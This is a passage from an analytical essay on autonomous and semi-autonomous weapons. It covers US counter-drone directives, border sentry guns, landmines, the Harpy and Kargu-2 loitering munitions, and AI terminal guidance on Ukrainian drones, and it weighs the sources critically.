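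A second memo, dated 28 September 2026, is meant to get equipment to those commanders faster. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the memo requires officials to treat delay as an operational risk. An official who refuses a request must sign an explanation and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's counter-drone body. If an office does not answer within 30 days, the requester must notify Hegseth's office. ExecutiveGov adds that lawyers should normally review a weapon within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. The armed services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk.

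The Pentagon said the September memo "does not change existing policies or procedures governing operational c-UAS use", in a release that The St. Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. It also said the memo does not authorise breaking the law or compromising public safety. The delays in question last weeks or months and involve radio frequencies, software permits and safety paperwork. The published descriptions include no change that would let a weapon fire without an operator's approval where that approval was previously required.

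Hegseth issued a corrected copy of his counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November. It instructs senior officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force, according to Vincent (2026) in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. The corrections remove references to a deputy general counsel and send completed legal reviews through the task force's own legal adviser.

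Recording the risks of delay is reasonable, since a base without a working defence is also at risk, and officials who can always ask for one more test may never approve anything. But the published rules require a written explanation for a refusal and do not appear to require one for an approval. This gives an official who is unsure whether a turret can tell a light aircraft from a drone a new reason to approve it. Reusing another base's safety review saves time, but the results may not apply where the air traffic is different.

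A separate agreement between five departments, announced on 9 November, gives the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) a role in addressing that concern. The FAA is to quickly assess the safety of proposed systems, supply data on unsafe conditions and recommend ways to reduce the risk. It can also restrict the airspace around a system if it thinks more protection is necessary. The departments did not publish the agreement or say in their announcement whether the FAA can stop a deployment it considers unsafe.

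## Border sentry guns that can fire at people

The automatic defences described so far fire at missiles, rockets, drones and aircraft. They are both defensive and aimed at objects, so they cannot show which of these features makes armed forces willing to let them fire by themselves. A robotic sentry gun, a turret that watches a border or a base, is also defensive, but it targets people.

Boulanin and Verbruggen found only three models of such guns in 2017. Two are South Korean: Samsung Techwin's SGR-A1 and DODAAM's Super aEgis II. Their makers intended them for the Demilitarized Zone (DMZ), the buffer strip between North and South Korea. The third is Sentry Tech, made by the Israeli company Rafael, which Israel mounted on towers along its fence with Gaza.

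### What the guns detect and who fires

All three look for people with ordinary and infrared cameras. The table gives published figures, most of which probably come from the makers.

| Gun | Range at which it detects a person | Weapon | Who warns the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGR-A1 | 3.2 km by day, 1.6 km at night | Light machine gun, effective to 800 m | Operator or recorded voice |
| Super aEgis II | 3 km by day, 2.2 km at night | 12.7 mm machine gun | The gun's own speech system |
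| Sentry Tech | Not public | 7.62 mm machine gun | Operator |

The figures for the SGR-A1 come from *The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green 2015), an essay that defends such guns. The trade site SecurityInformed lists a longer detection range of 4 kilometres, but a range for tracking a person of only 2 kilometres, or 1 kilometre at night.

When an SGR-A1 or a Sentry Tech detects somebody, it reportedly alerts an operator, who takes control. The operator watches the person through the gun's camera, warns them over its loudspeaker, and decides whether to shoot after seeing how they react. Each SGR-A1 reportedly needs at least two people, an operator and a commander.

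Operators often have minutes to make a decision that a Phalanx crew would have to make in seconds. A person running at 4 metres a second would take 10 minutes to get from the edge of the SGR-A1's daytime detection range to the point where its machine gun is effective, and a little over three minutes at night. Operators have less time if hills or trees hide people until they are much closer, or if an attacker has a rifle and can fire from a distance.

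Observers in a command centre activate Israel's guns by remote control, according to Aviation Week's *Israel Defends Gaza Border With Remote-Control Guns*. Michigan Public's *The View Of Gaza, On 24/7 Video* (2016), a report by a radio journalist who visited the base at Nahal Oz, describes soldiers in a windowless room a couple of miles from one gun. Each soldier watches three screens with five views apiece. If a Gazan comes too close to the fence, a soldier marks the spot with a red diamond, which sets off a siren and sends the position to commanders or to troops in the field. In this account, a person also does the classifying, which the Phalanx's software does automatically.

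Israel has also put remote-controlled turrets in the West Bank. Residents of the Al Arub refugee camp told the Los Angeles Times (2022) that the turrets there had repeatedly drenched the camp in gas, and that they kept their doors and windows shut.

### Conflicting claims about automatic fire

The Super aEgis II is the clearer of the two South Korean cases, because its maker openly offered an automatic mode. The design included a speech system for questioning and warning people before the gun fired, so an early report in New Atlas was unfair to describe the gun in that mode as "firing first and asking questions later".

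After prospective buyers asked for safeguards against mistakes, DODAAM offered the gun with a human in, on or out of the loop. The company says all its customers keep a human in the loop, which means an operator must enter a password before the gun can fire. Reported customers include Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which use the gun to guard air bases and other important sites.

The company had a reason to reassure the public, and outsiders cannot inspect the settings. Still, the account of why it added the safeguards is fairly credible, because a company selling an automatic gun would be unlikely to invent buyers who distrusted the gun.

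For the SGR-A1, even the existence of an automatic mode is in dispute. Velez-Green sets out the evidence:

- In 2007 the leader of Samsung's design team said that a human, and not the robot, should make the ultimate decision to shoot.
- In the same year Samsung told *Popular Science* that a person had to engage a key before pressing the "fire" button.
- A study for the US Office of Naval Research reported that the gun had an autonomous function, and several news organisations have reported the same.
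- In 2010 a Samsung spokesman said that the robots "cannot automatically fire at detected foreign objects or figures".

Velez-Green takes the first statement to imply that the gun can decide for itself, since otherwise there would be no need to say that it shouldn't. But an engineer could say the same of a gun that cannot fire on its own. The news reports may also be repeating one another, in which case their number adds little. Hall reported in 2015 that people operate the gun but can switch it to automatic. Samsung's denials are specific, but Velez-Green suspects that the company could not have admitted to an automatic mode after the bad press the gun received. The evidence does not settle whether the gun can fire on its own.

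Sources also disagree about whether the guns ever stood in the DMZ. Boulanin and Verbruggen write that they did not, because the 1953 armistice prohibits weapons there. Military Periscope's *Armed Combat Robots Tested On DMZ* (2010) cites South Korea's Yonhap news agency in reporting a trial of an armed SGR-1, apparently the same gun, at a guard post on the southern side of the zone. The two accounts may be compatible, because a trial is not a permanent deployment. But the armistice is weak evidence that the guns were absent, because guard posts in the zone have held machine guns despite it. The SGR-A1 had been retired by 2017.

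On 3 May 2020, North Korean bullets hit a South Korean guard post in the DMZ. The post had one of those machine guns, a heavy K-6 that soldiers could fire from a control room, though it was not one of the three sentry robots. According to Yang, a reporter for Asia Economy, the bullets struck at about 7.41 a.m., and a battalion commander ordered return fire at 7.56. The crew tried to fire the K-6 from 8.01 to 8.04, but its firing pin had broken. They first returned fire with another machine gun, 32 minutes after the attack.

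Automatic fire would have removed the 15-minute wait for an order, but the firing pin would still have been broken. The wait was also not clearly harmful. South Korea's Joint Chiefs of Staff later maintained that the North Koreans had fired by accident, and nobody would have had time to consider that possibility if a gun had returned fire within seconds.

None of these accounts describes a sentry gun that chose a person and fired without an operator's command. One gun had an automatic mode and another may have had one, but in documented use, operators control the guns remotely.

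### Why a person is harder to classify

David Akerson of the University of Denver told Hall that defences such as the Phalanx target only an incoming rocket, "which has already established hostility". A real missile flying at a ship is clearly an attack, and defences can identify it by its speed and heading, although friendly aircraft sometimes match the same criteria, as they did with Patriot in 2003.

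Sentry guns recognise people mainly by heat and movement, so according to Boulanin and Verbruggen they cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers. A person walking towards a fence may be a soldier, a farmer looking for a lost goat, or somebody trying to defect. Better cameras would not fully solve this problem, because the difference often lies in what the person intends to do.

A sentry gun would have to recognise soldiers and also tell whether they were surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, including who and what may be attacked, protects soldiers in both cases. A ship gun that fires at missiles does not need to make this distinction.

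The makers have tried to add tests of whether a person is a threat. The SGR-A1 can reportedly recognise raised arms as a sign of surrender, but a badly wounded soldier may be unable to raise them. The Super aEgis II can supposedly sense explosives under a person's outer clothing. Its maker, DODAAM, was also reportedly developing software to identify friend or foe from the uniform, but a defecting soldier wears the same uniform as an attacking one. A spoken warning helps only if the person can hear it, understands the language and has time to obey.

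A human operator can misjudge all this too, particularly when watching through a camera from a couple of miles away. At Nahal Oz, an Israeli soldier pointed out a man with a motorcycle in an olive grove and said he belonged to Hamas, which the visiting reporter could not check. But an operator can wait, repeat the warning, ask a patrol to go and look, or remember that the same farmer came by yesterday. People on foot move slowly, so the operator can often do several of these things before deciding.

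### A closed zone as a substitute for recognition

Velez-Green proposes controlling access to the area so that the gun doesn't have to identify people. If nobody may lawfully enter a fenced and marked strip, and civilians actually stay out, the gun only needs to detect that someone is there. He argues that the DMZ is such a place because most North Korean refugees leave through China, and he writes that Samsung's engineers programmed the SGR-A1 to treat any human in the zone as an enemy. He would not put automatic guns on the US-Mexico border, where hardly anyone who crosses is a military threat.

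This argument is serious, and it resembles the case for letting a captain switch on a ship's gun over empty sea, where people have already removed most of the harmless things it might hit. Some of the lawyers Boulanin and Verbruggen describe also think automatic fire could be lawful in an area where no civilians can reasonably be expected and the circumstances make the force proportionate. Others think it would be unlawful anywhere to let a gun fire automatically if it cannot tell civilians from soldiers.

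The argument that a sentry gun can treat everyone who crosses the border as an enemy does not quite hold in the DMZ, one of the best places in the world to test it. DW reports that in 2017 a North Korean soldier fled to the South while his own side fired heavily. Such a gun would have shot at him too. SOFX describes about 20 North Korean soldiers, carrying tools such as pickaxes, who are believed to have crossed the line by mistake. They went back after South Korean troops broadcast warnings and fired into the air. In another incursion reported by DW, soldiers also turned back after warning shots.

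Those groups were combatants, so the zone had kept civilians away, as Velez-Green expects. Shooting them would still have been a bad decision, because they were leaving or lost, and killing 20 soldiers could have started a much larger fight. A gun could follow a rule to warn before firing, but somebody would then have to decide how long it should wait, and whether a man who keeps walking with a pickaxe is attacking or has not heard the warning.

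The argument is weaker for the Gaza fence. Israel restricted access to land near it, but the soldiers at Nahal Oz could still see farmers, donkeys and a tractor from their side. The restrictions also cut Gazans off from valuable farmland, and keeping people out of such a zone can seriously harm those who have done nothing wrong. The West Bank has no such zone, and some turrets there overlook homes.

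Velez-Green's second argument for automatic fire is that waves of attackers at several points could overwhelm operators, and a sniper could escape while an operator approves the shot. Defenders make the same saturation argument about drones, and commanders could partly solve this problem by adding operators. He adds that a gun able to repel such an attack would deter North Korea from trying one. That may be true, but he also credits the remotely operated version with much of the benefit, since its cameras don't get tired or distracted.

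The attack of 7 October 2023 is a poor example for either side of the debate over automatic fire. According to Middle East Eye's *Israel to deploy automated weapons in occupied West Bank, report says*, Hamas used drones to disable the tower guns in the first hours, and its fighters then crossed into Israel. An automatic mode would not have helped, because the guns were already disabled.

### Anti-personnel mines

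Armies already had anti-personnel mines, which are much simpler than sentry guns and also defend ground by attacking whoever enters it. A mine explodes when a person touches it. Nobody watches, gives a warning or approves the explosion, and the mine's target profile may be only a certain weight on a plate. Matthew Bolton, a political scientist whom Hall interviewed, calls mines an "analogue" autonomous weapon.

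Most countries have banned anti-personnel mines. The Ottawa Convention, signed in 1997 and in force since 1999, prohibits their use, production, stockpiling and transfer, and has 162 member countries. Members must also clear mined land, destroy their stocks and help victims, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026).

Mines are banned partly because they explode whether a soldier or a child sets them off, and partly because they stay in the ground after the fighting ends. Some mines and other explosives still in the ground date from the two World Wars, according to Global Issues' *UN urges adherence to mine ban treaty* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest total since 2020. Civilians made up 84 per cent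 of the victims whose status was known. These figures include casualties from unexploded shells and bombs, so they overstate the harm from anti-personnel mines alone.

A sentry gun in automatic mode would share the first fault but not necessarily the second. Its owner can switch it off, move it, or take it away when the war ends, which Akerson mentions as an argument for replacing mines with robots. The gun can also give a warning. But a gun whose sensors reach three kilometres covers far more ground than one mine, and a mistaken rule could make it shoot many people before an operator could switch it off.

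In 2025 and 2026 five countries became the first to leave the convention. They were Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and finally Poland, whose withdrawal took effect on 20 February 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). In a joint statement published by the Polish Ministry of National Defence, the Polish and Baltic defence ministers cited the growing military threat from Russia and Belarus and said they wanted their forces to have "flexibility and freedom of choice" in defending NATO's eastern border. Finland also cited the Russian threat, as Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel* reports.

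The four ministers also said that their countries remained committed to humanitarian law and the protection of civilians, according to LRT. Marking minefields and keeping careful records could reduce the danger to civilians, but would not improve a mine's ability to recognise them. The case for leaving the treaty depends on the size of the threat. Poland plans to acquire almost 15 million mines, and Finland intends to start producing a million in 2028. Ukraine remains a member but says it has suspended the treaty during its war with Russia and has been using mines. The Landmine Monitor, which tracks compliance, considers the suspension unlawful.

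### Why defence was not enough

A defensive purpose does not seem to be enough to justify letting a weapon fire at people automatically, since buyers of the Super aEgis II asked for safeguards and most countries gave up their anti-personnel mines. The exemption for defensive systems in the US directive on autonomous weapons does not cover those that target people, and the International Committee of the Red Cross wants to prohibit all autonomous weapons that do so.

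The sentry guns alone do not show how much of this caution comes from the target being a person. Their operators usually have time to decide, so they lose little by refusing automatic fire, whereas a ship's crew that refused it against a fast missile could lose the ship. Mines are better evidence, because most governments banned them even though that meant giving up a weapon that works when no soldier is there to fire.

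That acceptance can change when a government feels threatened enough, as the five withdrawals show. It also varies between weapons. Israel and South Korea have not joined the mine treaty, and the DMZ contains mines that kill whoever steps on them, yet in both countries' documented practice, a soldier gives the command to fire border guns.

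## Harpy, Kargu-2 and other munitions that search for their own targets

Israel's Harpy is a loitering munition that searches for and attacks radars. Unlike the country's border guns, it selects its own target. Israel developed it around 1990, so attack weapons without human target selection have existed for more than 30 years. Israel has sold the Harpy and similar weapons to numerous countries.

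Munitions that search for their own targets are still unusual. In 2017 Boulanin and Verbruggen found only four loitering munitions in service that could find, track and attack a target without human help after launch. All four were Israeli: the Harpy, two upgrades called the Harop and the Harpy NG, and the Orbiter 1K. Operators fly most other loitering munitions by remote control.

### How the Harpy finds a radar

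An air defence radar gives away its position whenever it transmits, so its crew often switches it off when they fear an attack. A missile that homes in on the signal then has nothing to follow. In its 1982 war in Lebanon, Israel combined such missiles with decoy drones and had great success against air defences. The Harpy grew out of that experience. It can stay over an area and wait for a crew to switch on its radar.

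Before launch, the Harpy's users enter the area to search and the kinds of radar signal that count as targets. The Harpy flies there by satellite navigation or along a set route, then turns on a receiver. Software compares each signal the receiver picks up with the stored list, using features such as frequency and the interval between pulses. If a signal matches, the Harpy dives at the source and explodes. The Harpy NG can also rank its targets, and moves on to secondary ones if it can't find the primary ones. Most loitering munitions destroy themselves if they find nothing.

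A commander who launches a Harpy knows where it will search, what kind of radar it will attack and how long it can stay in the air. He does not know whether it will attack at all or, if it does, which radar it will hit, exactly where that radar will be, when the attack will happen or who will be nearby.

A pilot who fires a homing missile at a radar knows much more about his target than someone who launches a munition that searches for its own, because he has detected that particular radar. He can still misidentify it, as an American pilot did in 2003 when he hit a Patriot radar that he thought was Iraqi. But that pilot had chosen the radar himself, and investigators could ask him why.

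Boulanin and Verbruggen write that loitering munitions hunting radars on their own work "very much like an anti-radiation missile". The two weapons can have much the same kind of seeker, but they differ in how much ground they may search and for how long.

### How area and time affect control

A munition that flies at 50 metres a second for two hours covers 50 × 7,200 = 360,000 metres, or 360 kilometres. A missile that flies at 300 metres a second and searches for its last 10 seconds covers 3 kilometres. The largest area that either can search is

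speed × search time × width of the strip its sensor covers.

If both sensors cover a strip 2 kilometres wide, the missile can search 6 square kilometres and the munition up to 720, roughly the size of Singapore. Nobody knows everything in an area that large, but a person who has pointed the missile at a ship or a radar has a fair idea of what else is in the 6 square kilometres it can search.

The munition in the example resembles the Mini Harpy, which Israel Aerospace Industries introduced in 2019. Kayser (2021), in *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems*, a paper for the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, reports that it can fly for two hours and loiters at 55 to 85 knots. At those speeds, it would cover about 200 to 315 kilometres in two hours.

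A commander can shrink the search area by making the munition circle over one valley, but that doesn't shorten the search, and the commander's information gets older as it continues. The table shows how far a civilian lorry at 36 kilometres an hour could travel while each weapon is searching or in the air. The times for the Switchblade, a small American munition, and the Harpy NG come from Boulanin and Verbruggen, and those for the Kargu and Mini Harpy come from Kayser.

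| Weapon | Longest time | How far the lorry could drive |
|---|---|---|
| Missile in the example | 10 seconds | 100 m |
| Switchblade | 10 minutes | 6 km |
| Kargu | 30 minutes | 18 km |
| Mini Harpy | 2 hours | 72 km |
| Harpy NG | 9 hours | 324 km |

A lorry that was nowhere near the target at launch could be parked beside it when a Harpy NG dives. The age of the information used at launch matters a great deal if nobody is watching the target, but less if an operator is watching through the munition's camera, as is usual with the Switchblade and the Kargu.

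A tight limit on where and how long a munition can search can replace some of the judgement a person would otherwise exercise over each attack. It also makes the weapon less useful, since a radar crew that knows a munition lasts two hours can keep its radar off for that long. But the attacker may not mind, because the radar cannot guide missiles at his aircraft while it is off.

### Why a radar seemed an acceptable target

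The Harpy attracted less public alarm than later weapons with image recognition, mainly because it attacks radars. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone warfare, explained to The Verge in 2021 that a child in the street "isn't going to have a high-powered radar in their backpack", but that image recognition might mistake the child for a soldier. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a case study by Rešlová in the Red Cross's online casebook, reprints the article.

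This is a good argument about classification. Airports, weather stations and merchant ships have radars too, but their signals generally differ from those of a radar that guides missiles, and the people who compile the stored list can leave them off. The Harpy also does not have to judge whether a person is a soldier or is trying to surrender. (A radar may have a crew, of course, and an attack on this materiel target can kill them.)

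Germany, Britain and the United States began developing loitering munitions that could attack on their own, but all three cancelled them. Boulanin and Verbruggen list cost and technical problems among the reasons, but name the controversy over autonomous targeting as a key one. The US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to own a weapon that it could not control at all times.

Even when a target has a distinctive signal, attacking it can harm civilians nearby. Suppose the enemy parks a mobile radar beside a hospital. The Harpy's receiver measures only the radar's signal, so the software can classify the target correctly and the explosion can still kill patients. A commander who had chosen that particular radar could have checked its surroundings on a map or sent a drone to photograph them. The Harpy's commander would have had to check the whole search area, which is practical for a stretch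 of desert or a small island but much less so for 720 square kilometres of towns and farmland. Even then, the radar could have moved beside the hospital after the check.

While the munition is in the air, friendly troops may also capture the radar, its crew may surrender, or a ceasefire may begin. Some armies use the same radar models as their enemies, and the signal does not show which side is operating the radar. The original Harpy has no mode in which an operator takes part after launch, so a commander who learns that the situation has changed cannot count on stopping the attack.

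Israel Aerospace Industries says of the Mini Harpy that targets now "blink" for a few seconds at a time, which leaves an operator little chance to consider an attack. Radio links can also fail over enemy territory. These are real reasons to let a munition choose its own targets, but they are weaker than the case for an automatic ship gun, because an attacker who hesitates over a radar can usually wait for another opportunity. The difference is smaller when the radar is guiding missiles at the attacker's own aircraft.

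### The Harop and its operator

The Harop kept the Harpy's ability to hunt radars by itself, and added cameras and a mode that involves an operator. Boulanin and Verbruggen write that its autonomous mode seems to be reserved for attacks on air defences. For targets such as armoured vehicles, the Harop searches with optical and infrared sensors while an operator supervises. The operator can abort the dive until a few seconds before impact and then order the munition to circle again, destroy itself or, in some cases, fly home.

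Boulanin and Verbruggen call this arrangement "human-in-the-loop". If the operator only has the power to abort, the Harop is closer to an operator-supervised weapon. The division is clearer in the Mini Harpy, at least in the mode Kayser describes, where a person with a video feed approves the strike. The company also advertises a "fully autonomous" option but doesn't make clear what that involves. Kayser thinks it most likely means attacking without approval.

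Azerbaijan used the Harop against Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh in April 2016, reportedly with an operator in the loop. Boulanin and Verbruggen, relying on an Azerbaijani defence website, report six hits on targets including artillery, air defences, a military runway and a bus full of volunteers. The website had reasons to present the attacks as careful and precise. But an operator's involvement in the attacks on the bus and runway is plausible, because neither target emits radar signals that the Harop's radar-hunting mode could have detected. The air defences could have been hit in either radar-hunting or operator-controlled mode.

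The bus also shows that adding an operator can widen a weapon's range of targets as well as restrain its use. A Harpy can attack only sources of the signals on its list, whereas the Harop's camera and operator let it attack almost anything a person can recognise on a screen, including a vehicle carrying people.

The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) lists a Harpy, identified on 6 April 2020, among the weapons transferred to forces in Libya supporting the government in Tripoli. The entry does not describe an attack.

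### What the UN panel wrote about the Kargu-2

The same UN report made a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, far more famous than the Harpy. It is a small quadcopter that dives at its target and explodes. Its maker, the state-owned company STM, has said it uses onboard machine learning against "stationary or mobile targets (i.e. vehicle, person etc.)". In its half-hour flight it can search much less ground than a Harpy, but recognising a soldier in a camera image is far harder than recognising a military radar's signal.

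In March 2020 Libya's UN-recognised government, with Turkish support, began an offensive against the forces of Khalifa Haftar. The UN panel that monitored the arms embargo wrote that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems", with the Kargu-2 as its example, had "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops. It also mentioned other loitering munitions. It said users had programmed the autonomous systems to attack without needing a data connection to an operator, which it called "in effect, a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

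When journalists noticed the passage, some reported the first killing by an autonomous weapon. A Business Insider headline, reproduced by EurAsian Times, described a "rogue killer drone" that had hunted a person "without being instructed to". The passage does not support "rogue", because a drone that attacks what its users programmed it to attack is following instructions.

The panel also does not write that a Kargu-2 killed anyone. It used the phrase "significant casualties" for the Pantsir air defence systems of Haftar's troops, but The Verge's article applied it to the troops themselves. The word "or" in the passage leaves open whether a Kargu-2, a larger drone with a remote pilot or another loitering munition carried out any given attack. The passage gives no date or place for an attack by a Kargu-2. Elsewhere, the panel lists the weapon as identified on 27 May, two months after the offensive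 began.

The sentence about data connectivity is the strongest evidence for autonomous use, but it too is ambiguous. A munition can work without a radio link and still attack only what a person has chosen. Kayser notes that a user can enter a target's coordinates and let the Kargu fly there by itself, and terminal guidance can steer a drone to an object that a pilot has already marked. The word "find" suggests that the Kargu-2 searched for its own targets. But the panel wrote that the munition's users had programmed it to attack without a link, which doesn't establish that it did so.

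It is also unclear how the panel knew. For this part of its report, it cites confidential military sources, the UN mission in Libya, published papers, its own analysis and social media commentary, but gives no separate source for the claim about programming. The French military site Theatrum Belli objects that the panel worked mainly at a distance because of the war and the pandemic, and that it could hardly have established that the drones were flying autonomously without intercepting their radio signals. One of the confidential sources may have had such intercepts or known how the drones were set up, but outsiders cannot check this.

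### The maker's denial and the experts' readings

STM denied the claim. Its chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, told Nikkei Asia that an operator has to press a button for the Kargu-2 to attack and can cancel the attack until the last moment, according to EurAsian Times. He said the drone's autonomy was for navigation and "differentiating humans, animals, vehicles".

STM's denial deserves some weight because the company knows how the drone works, but STM also had a strong interest in denying the claim because it hoped to export the weapon. Software that can tell a human from an animal already performs much of the classification that an autonomous attack would need. Kayser points out that STM's belief that a human should be involved does not make an autonomous attack technically impossible.

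İsmail Demir, who headed Turkey's defence procurement agency, also rejected the report. He said the Turkish armed forces had a clear procedure for giving the final order, according to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*. His statement is only indirect evidence about Libya, where the panel described Turkish advisers helping Libyan forces, because it does not establish who controlled each drone or whether they followed Turkish procedure.

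Experts disagreed about how strongly the passage implied autonomous use. Kallenborn thought that it "heavily implies" this, but in his best-known statement he said only that if such an attack had killed anyone, it would probably be the first known case of its kind. Jack McDonald of King's College London was more sceptical. He accepted that the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously, but said "we don't necessarily know if it was". He also noted that the fighting involved howitzers and long-range missiles, so it would be difficult to attribute any death to one drone.

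McDonald's reading is closer to the evidence. The panel had information that it did not publish, which is a reason not to dismiss its claim, but the published text establishes only that the weapon was reported to be capable of autonomous attack, not that it carried out a particular one. The matter was still disputed in July 2026, when Just Security reported that some analysts believed the weapon had been fully autonomous and that STM contested this.

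In the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law, thinks the important questions are whether the drone could distinguish fighters from civilians and whether its users had confined it to places where civilians were unlikely to be, rather than the argument over the first death. He believes that a commander who limits the drone's use in this way can meet most of his legal duties without approving each attack.

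That solution has limits in Nasu's own example. The people the panel described were retreating, and some of them may have been wounded or ready to surrender. Software that looks for dropped rifles has the same weakness as a sentry gun that looks for raised arms. A badly wounded man may be unable to drop his rifle or raise his arms, and keeping civilians out of the area would not protect him.

Further footage from Libya would probably not settle what happened because, as Kallenborn put it, autonomy is "a matter of programming". Investigators would need the drone's settings, the control station's records or intercepted radio traffic. They face the same difficulty with newer weapons such as the V2U, a Russian munition that Ukrainian intelligence has described as autonomous.

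## Attack drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine

In Ukraine, software is taking over the end of many drone attacks because jamming often cuts the pilot's radio link just before the drone reaches its target. Unless the drone can finish the attack alone, it will probably miss. Ship guns such as the Phalanx are automated for a different reason. Their crews may not have time to approve a shot, whereas a drone pilot usually does, because the drone can take minutes to reach its target.

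Many of these weapons are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers by watching video from the drone's camera.

### Where the link fails

CSIS's March 2025 paper *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. It describes portable jammers that protect a valuable vehicle or gun within a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres, and larger equipment that jams much wider areas, including a strip about 60 kilometres wide along Russia's border. Ukrainian jammers sometimes disrupt Ukrainian drones too.

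Links also fail without jamming. The formula for a ship's radar horizon also applies to a pilot's antenna. If the antenna is 4 metres high and the drone is 20 kilometres away over flat ground, the drone drops below the horizon at a height of about 8 metres. Hills and buildings can block the signal much sooner. The Hornet, a mid-range attack drone, communicates through a Starlink satellite terminal and can lose its connection in a steep dive, according to UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, which relays a Business Insider report from August 2026.

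How much a drone's software has to do without the pilot depends on the kind of jamming. Suppose an FPV drone flies at 25 metres a second and its software can lock onto a target from 1 kilometre away, the average in combat according to CSIS. If local jamming covers the last 300 metres, the pilot can mark the target 700 metres before the drone reaches the jamming, and the software has to fly only the last 12 seconds alone. Local jamming is therefore a good reason to let software finish an attack, but a poor reason to let it choose the target. Wide-area jamming can cut the link long before any target comes into view, so the pilot cannot mark one.

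### Terminal guidance, step by step

CSIS describes the VGI-9, one of the most widely used terminal guidance systems. The pilot enters a PIN code, flies the drone towards the target area and watches the video. If jamming breaks the link on the way, a cruise control holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area. After finding a target, the pilot marks it on the screen and switches on the lock. The software then steers the drone into the target, which can be moving at up to 80 kilometres an hour. While the link lasts, the pilot can still adjust the drone's course, for example towards the thinner armour of a tank.

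The simplest trackers store the patch of pixels that the pilot marked and look for the most similar patch in each new picture. If the patch drifts to the right, the drone turns right. Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* compares this to the focus tracking in a good ordinary camera. A shadow or a line of trees can change the pixels enough to break the lock. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a module for roughly $50 to $100 that handles such changes better because a neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline. One algorithm follows the target while another flies the drone.

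VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* describes a Ukrainian attack on a Russian drone crew that had moved into abandoned warehouses near the village of Borysivka. Two Ukrainian pilots had tried to hit the warehouses with ordinary drones, but the drones crashed because of jamming. A third pilot, Lipa, flew a Bumblebee, a quadcopter with terminal guidance. His navigator confirmed the building by comparing the video with a digital map. Lipa said "locked" and flipped a switch. The Bumblebee lost its link as it neared the ground, but kept going and exploded against an outer wall. It was unclear whether the explosion hurt anyone.

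Lipa and his navigator chose that warehouse, so the Bumblebee was a semi-autonomous weapon even though nobody was steering it when it hit. The German torpedo that homed in on a ship's propeller worked on the same principle.

The scene around the target can change after the pilot marks it. The example drone takes 40 seconds to arrive from 1 kilometre away, and 80 seconds from 2 kilometres, the longest lock-on range that CSIS gives. In that time, a civilian car travelling at 36 kilometres an hour could drive 400 or 800 metres and stop beside the target, or a soldier could raise his hands to surrender. If the target is a lorry and passes behind trees, the software might lock on to a similar lorry when it searches for the target again. The pilot may not see any of this, and cannot stop the attack once the link is lost.

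### How much the hit rate improves

The published hit rates come from interviews and one manufacturer. CSIS reports the first two rows of the table, and the Kyiv Independent reports the third.

| Who gave the figure | Without terminal guidance | With terminal guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Front-line drone operators | 10–15% of most FPV missions; 30–50% for highly skilled pilots | Not given |
| Interviews with officials and manufacturers | 10–20% | 70–80% |
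| The Fourth Law's founder, citing preliminary results from one brigade | 20% | 80% |

If these figures are right, terminal guidance saves a lot of drones. If each attack succeeds or fails independently, a unit whose drones hit 15 per cent of the time must send 10 to have an 80 per cent chance of at least one hit. At a 75 per cent hit rate, two drones give it a 94 per cent chance. CSIS likewise estimates that terminal guidance cuts the number of drones needed per target from eight or nine to one or two. The saving could be larger against a jammer, which may stop all ten ordinary drones if they use the same frequency.

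The improvement over good pilots is smaller, from 30–50 per cent to 70–80 per cent. That is a factor of 1.4 to 2.7, compared with the factor of three to four that CSIS gives overall. Some of the benefit therefore probably comes from making up for pilots' inexperience. CSIS says a soldier can learn to use an autonomous targeting system in half an hour to a day.

None of these figures comes from a controlled trial of both kinds of drone against similar targets. Units that received the new modules first may have had better crews or easier targets. It is also unclear which flights the figures include. If a quarter of drones crash or run out of battery before the pilot marks a target, at most 75 per cent of the drones launched can hit one, even with perfect terminal guidance. A hit does not always destroy the target, either. CSIS writes that Ukrainian forces expect these drones to strike within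 a "reasonable radius", which is often enough to disable a tank but not to destroy it.

Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, told the Kyiv Independent that she suspected marketing was behind much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones. But Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses combat experience for a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Business Insider that the technology was "very useful", according to UNIAN. The claim that AI helps drone operators is credible, but how much it helps is not well established.

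The number of drones with terminal guidance is uncertain. Ukraine bought about 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, out of nearly 2 million. Breaking Defense (2025) reported Bondar's estimate that the military aimed to have such guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025. Kyiv Independent calls the technology "fairly standard issue" on FPV drones. But Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026), by the weapons specialist Amy McAuliffe, suggests that drones with autonomous functions are a small percentage of the millions that both sides have used. It also says that no reliable estimates exist.

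### Operation Spiderweb

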